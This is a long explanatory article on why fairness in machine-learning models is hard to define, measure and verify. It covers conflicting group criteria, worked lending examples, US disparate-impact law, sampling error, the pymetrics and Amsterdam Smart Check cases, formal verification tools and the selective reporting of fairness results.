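# Why fairness-aware machine learning is hard to verify and slow to be adopted by companies

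## What are fairness-aware methods, and what would it mean to verify one?

A fairness-aware method measures or reduces differences in how a machine learning model's predictions affect different groups of people. Banks, employers and courts use models trained on past records to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. These predictions can be more favorable or more accurate for some groups than for others.

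After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers spent more than a decade debating what makes a test fair. The debate faded at the end of the 1970s with several rival definitions still standing. Researchers returned to the same definitions around 2016, by which time courts and lenders were using machine learning.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that removing race and sex from the data does little to make a model fair, because other features carry much of the same information. A model that isn't given an applicant's race may still be given a postcode and a surname, which can indicate race. Researchers therefore look at how the model's decisions affect each group.

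### One lending model

For example, a bank might use a model to decide on loan applications from two groups, A and B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Each group submits 1,000 applications. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and in group B, 600 would. These shares, 80% and 60%, are the groups' base rates. Past discrimination in pay or housing could explain the whole gap, but the arithmetic below is the same whatever the cause.

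The model approves 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, and it makes some mistakes in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 340 |

Most fairness tests compare a few rates from a table like this one. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, here 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The true positive rate is the share of good payers whom the model approves, which is 90% in both groups (720 of 800 in group A and 540 of 600 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves, which is 40% in group A (80 of 200) and 15% in group B (60 of 400). Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 90% in both groups.

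### Four criteria, and one model's results

Write G for an applicant's group, Y = 1 for someone who would repay, and D = 1 for an approval. P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) is then the probability of approval among the members of group A who would repay. Four criteria come up again and again:

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 1).
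- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision: P(Y = 1 | G = A, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | G = B, D = 1).

The bank's model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, since both groups score 90% on each measure. It fails demographic parity because it approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other, and it fails equalized odds because it approves 40% of defaulters in the first group and 15% in the second. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which here is 60/80, or 0.75.

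So the bank could truthfully say that good payers have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, even though bad risks from group A are more than twice as likely to get a loan as bad risks from group B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Even a perfect model would fail the criterion, because a bank that knew who would repay would approve exactly the 800 and the 600 who do, giving an impact ratio of 0.75. Someone who thinks the 60% is itself the product of injustice may not find that second objection very persuasive. The disagreement is then about whether lending should reflect the gap or help to close it, which approval data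 can't settle.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict came to public notice through COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. These errors are false positives, because a positive here is a high-risk label, and they harm the defendant. Northpointe answered that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's records on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The gap in error rates remained at the higher cutoff preferred by critics, who had said ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low.

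Chouldechova's explanation is one line of algebra, and the lending example is enough to derive it. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p, so that pN of them would repay. The model approves a share of these equal to the true positive rate (TPR). By the definition of precision, every approved good payer comes with (1 − precision)/precision approved defaulters. Multiply the two to get the number of approved defaulters, divide by the (1 − p)N defaulters in the group, and the false positive rate (FPR) is

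FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

In both of the bank's groups, the last two factors are 1/9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.1. The first factor is 4 in group A (0.8/0.2) and 1.5 in group B (0.6/0.4), so the false positive rates are 40% and 15%. The bank does not control the base rate p, so once it has matched precision and the true positive rate across the groups, retraining cannot make the false positive rates equal.

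The same formula applies to COMPAS. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds in much the same way. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If TPR and FPR match across groups, the selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). The selection rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves defaulters as readily as good payers, which would make it useless to a bank.

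Many models give each person a score, which a later step turns into a decision. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that fairness conditions can conflict in the scores themselves, before any decision is made. The paper sets three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. Balance for the positive class means that people who repay get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who default.

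A short argument shows why the three rarely hold together. Suppose that in both groups, good payers average a score of s and defaulters average a score of t. Under calibration, a group's average score equals p, the share of its members who repay. That gives p × s + (1 − p) × t = p, or (1 − p) × t = p × (1 − s). Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this equation only if t = 0 and s = 1, which means every defaulter scores zero and every good payer scores one.

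All three conditions can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no decisions, prediction doesn't have to be quite perfect. A model that never approves a defaulter has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can turn away many good payers as long as it turns away the same share of them in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a human loan officer who assigns each applicant a probability faces the same limit.

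Fairness-aware methods can still be useful, since a model can do badly on every criterion at once, which leaves plenty of room to improve it. But calling a model "fair" is an incomplete claim until someone names the criterion.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can act on the data, on the training or on the outputs.

Reweighing is a simple data method. Suppose the bank's historical records look like its current applicants, with 800 of 1,000 repaying in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B. Overall, 70% of people repay, so if group and repayment were unrelated, each group would have 700 good payers and 300 defaulters. The developer weights each record by the expected count for its group and outcome divided by the actual count. Good payers in group A get 700/800, or 0.875, and defaulters in group A get 300/200, or 1.5. In group B the weights are 1.17 for good payers and 0.75 for defaulters.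 Both groups repay at 70% in the weighted data, and the developer trains an ordinary model on it. This does not guarantee that the model will meet any particular fairness criterion on real, unweighted applicants.

Adversarial training changes how the model learns. The developer trains two models together. One predicts repayment from the application, and the other, the adversary, predicts the applicant's group from the first model's score alone. Each training step adjusts the adversary to predict group better, and adjusts the first model to predict repayment better while making the adversary's predictions worse. The developer sets how much weight the first model gives to worsening the adversary's predictions. If even a strong adversary does no better than chance, the scores carry no information about group, and any single cutoff applied to them gives demographic parity. A weak adversary can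 do no better than chance even when the scores do carry information about group.

Output methods leave the trained model alone and alter its decisions. Hardt and colleagues begin with the true and false positive rates in each group, then search for the cheapest way of changing some decisions, at random if necessary, so that both rates match. In the example the model separates good payers from defaulters less well in group A, with a false positive rate of 40%. The method cannot sharpen it there, because the method works only with the decision and the group. It has to blunt the model in group B instead:

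1. Of the 600 people approved in group B, the bank picks one in thirty at random and refuses them. That leaves 580.
2. Of the 400 people refused in group B, it picks 30% at random and approves them. That adds 120.
3. Group B now has 700 approvals, of whom 540 would repay and 160 would default. Its true positive rate is still 90% and its false positive rate is now 40%, the same as in group A.

The result satisfies equalized odds, and the impact ratio rises to 0.875, which clears the four-fifths rule. But precision in group B has dropped from 90% to 77%, so predictive parity no longer holds. The bank has made 100 more bad loans. A lottery has also taken loans away from 18 people in group B who would have repaid them, and probably few of those people would consider this fair.

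When the model produces scores, the adjustment can be less strange. For equal opportunity, the bank needs only two fixed cutoffs, one per group. For each target true positive rate, it finds the cutoff that reaches that rate in each group and adds up the cost of bad loans and refused good customers. It then chooses the target with the lowest total cost. Either way, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this cost, because a lender that loses money when its model is weak on one group has a reason to gather better data about that group. Whether fairness has to reduce accuracy in general is a separate and much-disputed question.

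### Disparate impact and the less discriminatory alternative

US law had a test for discrimination long before any of these formulas existed. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without any intent to discriminate. Courts generally apply the doctrine in three steps, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes for employment. The plaintiff first shows that the practice affects a protected group differently. The employer may then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that there was a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that meets the same need with a smaller disparity and that the employer could have found without undue hardship.

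The four-fifths rule belongs to the first of these steps. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, adopted jointly with three other agencies in 1978. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. For example, the bank's ratio of 0.75 could easily be due to chance if it came from six approvals out of ten in one group and eight out of ten in the other. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can still justify its test. The guidelines cover employment, so applying the rule to loans extends it beyond its original scope.

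Machine learning has made it more practical to look for a less discriminatory alternative. An employer in 1978 might have had two written tests to choose between, whereas a developer today can train thousands of models on the same data and compare them. Suppose the bank found a second model that approved 780 people in group A and 640 in group B, and 90% of those approved in each group repaid. The impact ratio would be 0.82. Bad loans would rise from 140 to 142, but the bank would make 20 more loans in total. The second model looks like a less discriminatory alternative, and most people would probably expect the bank to adopt it.

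In real cases, a plaintiff cannot rely on a hypothetical alternative, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). There has to be evidence that the alternative would reduce the disparity, and courts disagree about how much evidence is enough. They have accepted that an alternative may bring some administrative cost, but they haven't set a limit. It is also unclear whether the second model would still meet "the same" business need if it had produced 160 bad loans. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) concludes that no purely quantitative definition is adequate and that the law has to rely on what is reasonable. Even if a developer automates the search for alternatives, somebody still has to judge whether one of them qualifies.

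The disparate impact doctrine is being challenged in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its credit-discrimination rule effective July 21, 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports. Two civil-society groups sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared in June that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. Even if the guidelines are withdrawn, employers could still be liable for disparate impact, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

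### Three meanings of "verified"

Suppose the bank says it has verified that its model is fair. It may mean that its staff computed the metric correctly, that the result still holds when the model is in use, or that they picked the right metric. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Hardt and colleagues point out that their criteria depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome, so an examiner needs only the small table of counts above to check that they were computed correctly. But some of those counts are hard to obtain. Demographic parity requires only decisions and group labels, and predictive parity also requires the repayment records of approved borrowers. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank can't observe because it never lent to them. The example above stipulated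 those numbers, but in practice someone has to estimate them, which adds error beyond the usual sampling error.

A correct figure can also go out of date. Say a recession hits group B harder and its base rate falls from 60% to 50%, while the model still approves 90% of good payers and 15% of defaulters there. Group B now gets 525 approvals, of which 450 are to people who repay. Its precision falls to 86%, compared with 90% in group A, and the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.66. The bank's claim of predictive parity is now false, even though the model hasn't changed. The claim of equal opportunity still holds, because this distribution shift didn't change the true positive rates. A risk score can also pass a test that the final decisions would fail, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, the score is often only one input to a judge's or doctor's decision.

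Hardt and colleagues showed that an examiner cannot tell whether the metric was the right one from scores, groups and outcomes alone. They described two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the most accurate score uses a marker of group membership, such as the language people speak at home, which has no bearing on repayment once the group is known, so using it looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which determines who repays and happens to differ between groups, and many people would accept that. Both scenarios produce exactly the same statistics for score, group and outcome, so any test that uses only those three must pass both scores or fail both. Seeing the input features helps little unless the examiner also knows what they mean or is willing to assume what causes what.

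Fairness also depends on how a score is used. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and observes that some risk scores are used to decide who gets a stricter penalty and others to decide who gets support. A false positive harms a defendant in the first setting but may help in the second, though the error rates could be identical.

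## How much can a fairness test on data prove?

Once a company has chosen a fairness criterion, it still has to estimate the relevant rates from a limited number of people. The estimate can be off by chance. Even an estimate that is accurate for the people tested can be wrong for those the model is later used on.

### Sampling error

Suppose a hiring model selects 50% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, so the impact ratio is exactly 0.8. If each group has 100 applicants, three more selections in the second group would lift the ratio to 0.86. A confidence interval gives a range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants. The usual 95% interval for the ratio s₁/s₂ is

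(s₁/s₂) × e^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)].

With 100 people per group, the two terms under the root are 0.6/40 and 0.5/50, which add up to 0.025, so SE is 0.158. The interval narrows slowly as the groups grow:

| Applicants per group | 95% interval for an impact ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With 100 applicants per group, the model might select the second group at little more than half the rate of the first, or it might slightly favor the second group.

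A significance test doesn't solve this problem. The gap between 50% and 40% is not statistically significant with 100 people per group, so an employer could truthfully report finding no significant disparity merely because it had too few applicants to detect one. Showing that a model satisfies the four-fifths rule takes far more data. If the model selects 42% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.84, each group needs about 3,800 applicants before the lower end of the confidence interval is above 0.8.

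US courts have long expected plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't just due to chance. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) argues that companies claiming their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny. That seems reasonable, although many small employers would then be unable to make the claim.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

Samples are even smaller for intersectional groups. Two sexes, seven race categories, two age bands and two disability categories make 2 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 56 groups. A company with 5,600 applicants would have an average of 100 per group, and some groups would have almost none.

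Comparing so many cells also produces false alarms. If a model gave everyone in 56 cells of 100 people each the same 50% chance of being selected, it would typically select about 61 or 62 people in the luckiest cell and 38 or 39 in the unluckiest. The worst impact ratio would be around 0.63, and about two dozen cells would fall below 0.8 by chance alone.

Ignoring the combinations isn't safe either. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a model chooses from equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. It selects every black man, every white woman and nobody else. Because it selects half of each sex and half of each race, it passes a test on sex and a test on race, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

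They propose weighting each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, then searching a large family of subgroups for the largest weighted gap. A 5-point gap affecting 10% of people then counts the same as a 50-point gap affecting 1%. The weighting reduces the noise from tiny subgroups. The data an auditor needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups. However, a model can treat a very small group terribly and still pass.

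Finding a badly treated subgroup can be hard. An auditor looking for one is in effect trying to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone, and Kearns and colleagues proved that this is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Ordinary machine learning methods still often do well in practice. The team used them to train models on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups. But when such a search finds no violation, it may have missed one.

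These violations also occur outside toy examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and co-authors. In that study, common fixes, including reweighing and adversarial training, often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

### What pooled figures hide

Gaps can also cancel out across jobs. Suppose a vendor's software selects 40% of group A and 60% of group B for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two, the software selects half of each group overall, so the pooled impact ratio is 1 even though the ratio for each job is 0.67. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, used the same two types of job to explain this effect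 to Dunham (2026) and said her team had found roughly this in real data.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each application, the software either recommended the person or didn't, and employers were unlikely to look further at anyone it hadn't recommended.

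Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and found the same. They then tested each position separately, because the guidelines define discrimination at the level of individual jobs. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction that limits false alarms across many tests.

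| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced. Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. In computer and mathematical occupations, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

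This is strong evidence that passing a test on pooled data can conceal disparities, but much weaker evidence that any employer broke the law. Watkins and Chen (2024) warn computer scientists in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* against treating the 0.8 threshold as the legal test. Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. But most applicants hadn't reported their race, which left too few people to test in some positions. The true number of affected positions is therefore probably higher.

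Testing each position separately does not show what happens to one person who applies to many employers. Pymetrics reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so the same low scores could count against an applicant repeatedly. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before their risk of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

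The disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove adverse impact from each model before releasing it. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author, told Stanford University (2026) that the team doesn't yet know what causes them. One possible cause is that the applicants for a job differed from the people in the data pymetrics used to build and check its model.

### When the population changes

Such a difference is called a distribution shift. The mix of groups, the base rates, or the applicants' other features may change. The relationship between features and outcomes may also change, for instance when a type of job no longer indicates a steady income.

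Fairness fixes can fail when the gaps between groups change, because developers tune them to the gaps in a particular dataset. Reweighing, for example, calculates its weights from past records. If the gap has since narrowed, the weights still correct for the old gap, and the model may favor the group it used to disadvantage.

Black and colleagues trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates. They trained one set on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, then applied it to a more rural part of the Boston area. The gap for logistic regression, a simple and widely used method, rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points. Its accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

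The researchers trained a second set of models, which predicted income, in California and tested them in Tennessee. The gap widened for all four. In both experiments, the model with the smallest gap in the original place did not have the smallest gap in the new place. Both experiments are small, but they fit earlier work that the paper reviews, including a study of US census data in which fairness could improve or worsen when researchers trained a model in one state and tested it in another.

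### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for its investigators to examine. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year but had no profit motive, and officials badly wanted to avoid another scandal. A national system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud had helped to bring down the Dutch government in 2021. Amsterdam consulted outside experts, tested for bias and later gave journalists several versions of the model. The resulting analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, follows one fairness fix from the first test to live use.

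The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. A false positive here is a person flagged for investigation who did nothing wrong. Investigators may demand that person's bank statements or visit their home. The city chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group.

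In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
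| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's criterion, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also ran the same test on its human caseworkers, which is unusual, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

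The data team then reweighed the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not merited it. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had not tried to correct other gaps, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between parents and non-parents had grown.

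Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that the fix might help migrants overall but still leave migrant women worse off. Kearns and colleagues had already described this problem.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In November 2023 the responsible official stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found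 were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The training data differed from the real population, with more than half of its past cases labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this can explain the excess flags, which a higher cutoff would have fixed, but finds the change in who was wrongly flagged harder to explain.

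The difference may also be partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% interval around "22% more often" would run from 8% less often to 61% more often. The city also had trouble reproducing some of its earlier figures when it reran the analysis for the journalists.

Commercial incentives can't explain this case, because a public body with a real interest in fairness applied a standard fix and got a good test result that didn't hold up in use. One project can't show how often this happens, and few organizations have published comparable results from before and after deployment.

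### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a program has a given property for every input the user cares about, instead of testing a sample. Verifying a group criterion also requires information about who applies, because selection rates depend on the mix of applicants. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) therefore adds a population model, a probability distribution over people's features.

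FairSquare, the tool in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), works roughly as follows:

1. It treats each possible applicant as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision program divides this space into a region of people it selects and a region of people it rejects.
2. It fills these regions with boxes and uses the population model to calculate the probability that an applicant falls in each box. The boxes in the selected region give a minimum for the selection rate, and the boxes in the rejected region give a maximum.
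3. It keeps adding boxes until the minimum and maximum for each group are close enough to settle whether the impact ratio clears the threshold.

The researchers tried FairSquare on 39 problems involving small models. It proved one small decision tree fair in about two seconds, but after 15 minutes it hadn't determined whether a larger tree was fair.

The verdicts also depended on the population model. When the researchers assumed that people's features were unrelated to each other, FairSquare either found a decision-making model fair or reached no verdict. With more realistic population models, in which features were correlated, it found many of the same decision-making models unfair. None of the decision trees used sex as an input, but some used features correlated with it. So a proof of group fairness is only as reliable as the population model it is based on. *Fairness as a Program Property*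 describes a scenario in which a government agency publishes an official population model based on census data. That would at least stop companies from choosing a convenient one, but it would not necessarily describe the people who apply to a particular employer.

VeriFair, from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), draws random people from the population model, runs the program on them and stops once it has enough results to decide whether the program is fair. Unlike FairSquare, it can be wrong, but the user sets the probability of error in advance and can make it extremely small, because simulating more people takes very little computation. VeriFair also scales much better, and handled a recurrent neural network more than 100,000 times the size of the largest network earlier fairness verifiers had handled. For group fairness, the size of the program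 being tested is therefore less of an obstacle than the population model.

Much of the later work avoids population models by verifying individual fairness, which requires the model to treat similar people alike. A simple version requires that changing only someone's protected attribute leaves the decision the same. A verifier can check this for one person at a time. Exact checks are often computationally infeasible for neural networks, so tools such as the one in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) calculate a region guaranteed to contain every possible output. The proof is complete if every output in that region is acceptable. Otherwise, the model may be unfair, or the region may just include outputs the model would never produce.

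*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from a network that already provably meets an individual fairness condition for all inputs. On the same kind of test, networks trained the ordinary way met the condition in 97% of cases on census data but only 26% on a law school dataset.

By September 2026, *NNV3* (2026), a general tool for verifying neural networks, could check small and medium-sized networks trained on census data in under a second per person. For 87% to 89% of the people tested, it proved that changing the protected attribute alone would not change the decision. It doesn't yet cover group fairness, which its developers plan to add.

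This "change one attribute" test is much weaker than it sounds. A model that never receives an applicant's sex passes it for every applicant, even if the model rejects most women because of their job titles.

### Choosing a test that the model passes

A tester who wants a good result rather than an honest answer has plenty of freedom to find one. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways to do this without reporting the bad results, which are searching within one metric and switching between metrics. Switching is easy because the criteria conflict. The bank in the earlier lending example could report that its model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, and leave out the two criteria it fails.

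A company can also pass by changing the sample. Suppose a model's true impact ratio is 0.75. With 100 applicants per group and a selection rate of 50% in the favored group, the model has about a 35% chance of scoring 0.8 or better by luck. A company that draws five separate samples and reports the best has an 88% chance of passing.

Black and colleagues call the general problem d-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until something looks significant. They split Boston mortgage records into training and test data in ten random ways and trained four types of model on each split, all designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20 percentage points, about twice that of the others. But on its best split the gap was 6.7 points, smaller than any other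 model's on that split. On a German credit dataset, its gap averaged 9.2 points and fell to 0.8 on the best split. A company could truthfully report either of the lower figures.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) took 61,440 models that predicted who had public health insurance and evaluated each one in 28 ways, without changing the model itself. They varied whether to merge the racial minorities into one group, whether to leave out certain small groups, and whether to test on everyone or only on a subset, such as the residents of Los Angeles. The score was the equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap). For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

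Very small groups probably explain much of the 94.5% figure. The smallest racial category made up 0.01% of the data, and when the test compares every category separately, a handful of people can create an enormous gap. The freedom to choose is still a problem, because merging small groups is a defensible response to noisy data but also an effective way to hide how the model treats them.

D-hacking can happen without bad faith. A company that searches hundreds of models for a less discriminatory alternative will tend to pick one whose disparity looks smaller on the test data, by chance, than it really is. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that even the order in which a model sees its training data can change its fairness results. The company can guard against this by testing the chosen model once more on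 data that it didn't use in the search. It also needs a reason to stop searching, and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The rule gives a limit, which holds with high probability, on how much the disparity could fall with more retraining. A company could show that limit to a court as evidence that it had searched in good faith.

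Black and colleagues recommend that companies specify their fairness tests in advance, keep a record of every analysis they run, and report confidence intervals and results from several data splits. If a company has committed to a metric, a cutoff, a list of groups and a sample before seeing any results, it can't quietly swap them afterwards. They also suggest that regulators keep their own secret test data, much as bank regulators don't always reveal their stress-test scenarios beforehand. Developers can learn to pass even a hidden test if they get enough attempts, so the regulator would have to refresh the data.

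Choosing the test in advance addresses selective reporting, but the metric may still be inappropriate or the sample unrepresentative. It would have done little for Amsterdam, which kept to its chosen criterion and published its hopes for the model before the pilot. Because the city kept measuring after the model went live and was willing to stop using it, it learned that its fix had failed.

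## How can a company test for bias without knowing people's race, sex or disability?

Amsterdam could compare Dutch with non-Dutch applicants because it had their nationality on file. Many companies know their customers' age and sex but not their race or whether they are disabled. Without those labels, a company can't calculate the group rates that the fairness criteria compare.

### Why companies lack the data

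The clearest case is US credit law, where Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The main exception is mortgages, where lenders usually have to ask. Some small-business lenders have to ask too. A lender may also ask as part of a voluntary "self-test" of its compliance, if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer. So the same bank may have race data for its home loans and none for its credit cards, even though discrimination is illegal in both.

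In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats race and health, but not sex or age, as special categories of data, which a company may process only on limited grounds.

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, studied how these rules work in practice inside companies. They interviewed 38 people from 26 organizations who either worked on algorithmic fairness or knew the policies around it. Most worked in the United States, and 34 worked at for-profit technology companies. In video calls of 60 to 75 minutes, the researchers asked them to describe specific attempts to use demographic data, including failed ones.

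Almost everyone called access to the data a significant barrier. Nearly all companies that collected their own data had data on sex and age, and often tested for bias on both. Few people outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, so most didn't test for racial bias. Vendors that sold models to other companies had very little sensitive data of any kind.

The law was only part of the reason. Few participants thought the GDPR banned such testing outright, but privacy teams turned down requests on the principle that a company shouldn't collect more data than it needs. Lawyers weighed the benefits of a bias test against the chance that the results would appear in a lawsuit. A company that finds a gap between groups and has no plan to fix it may be in a worse legal position than one that never tested for it.

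Users were wary too. When one social media team asked people whether they would share more about themselves, the consensus was no, and some asked what the platform would then stop showing them. A few practitioners weren't confident that their employers would use the data only for its intended purpose.

The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common each one is. The obstacles seem to persist. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Pillai, 2024) describes the same problem at LinkedIn and attributes it to platform choices, legal constraints and cultural norms.

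### Fairness through unawareness

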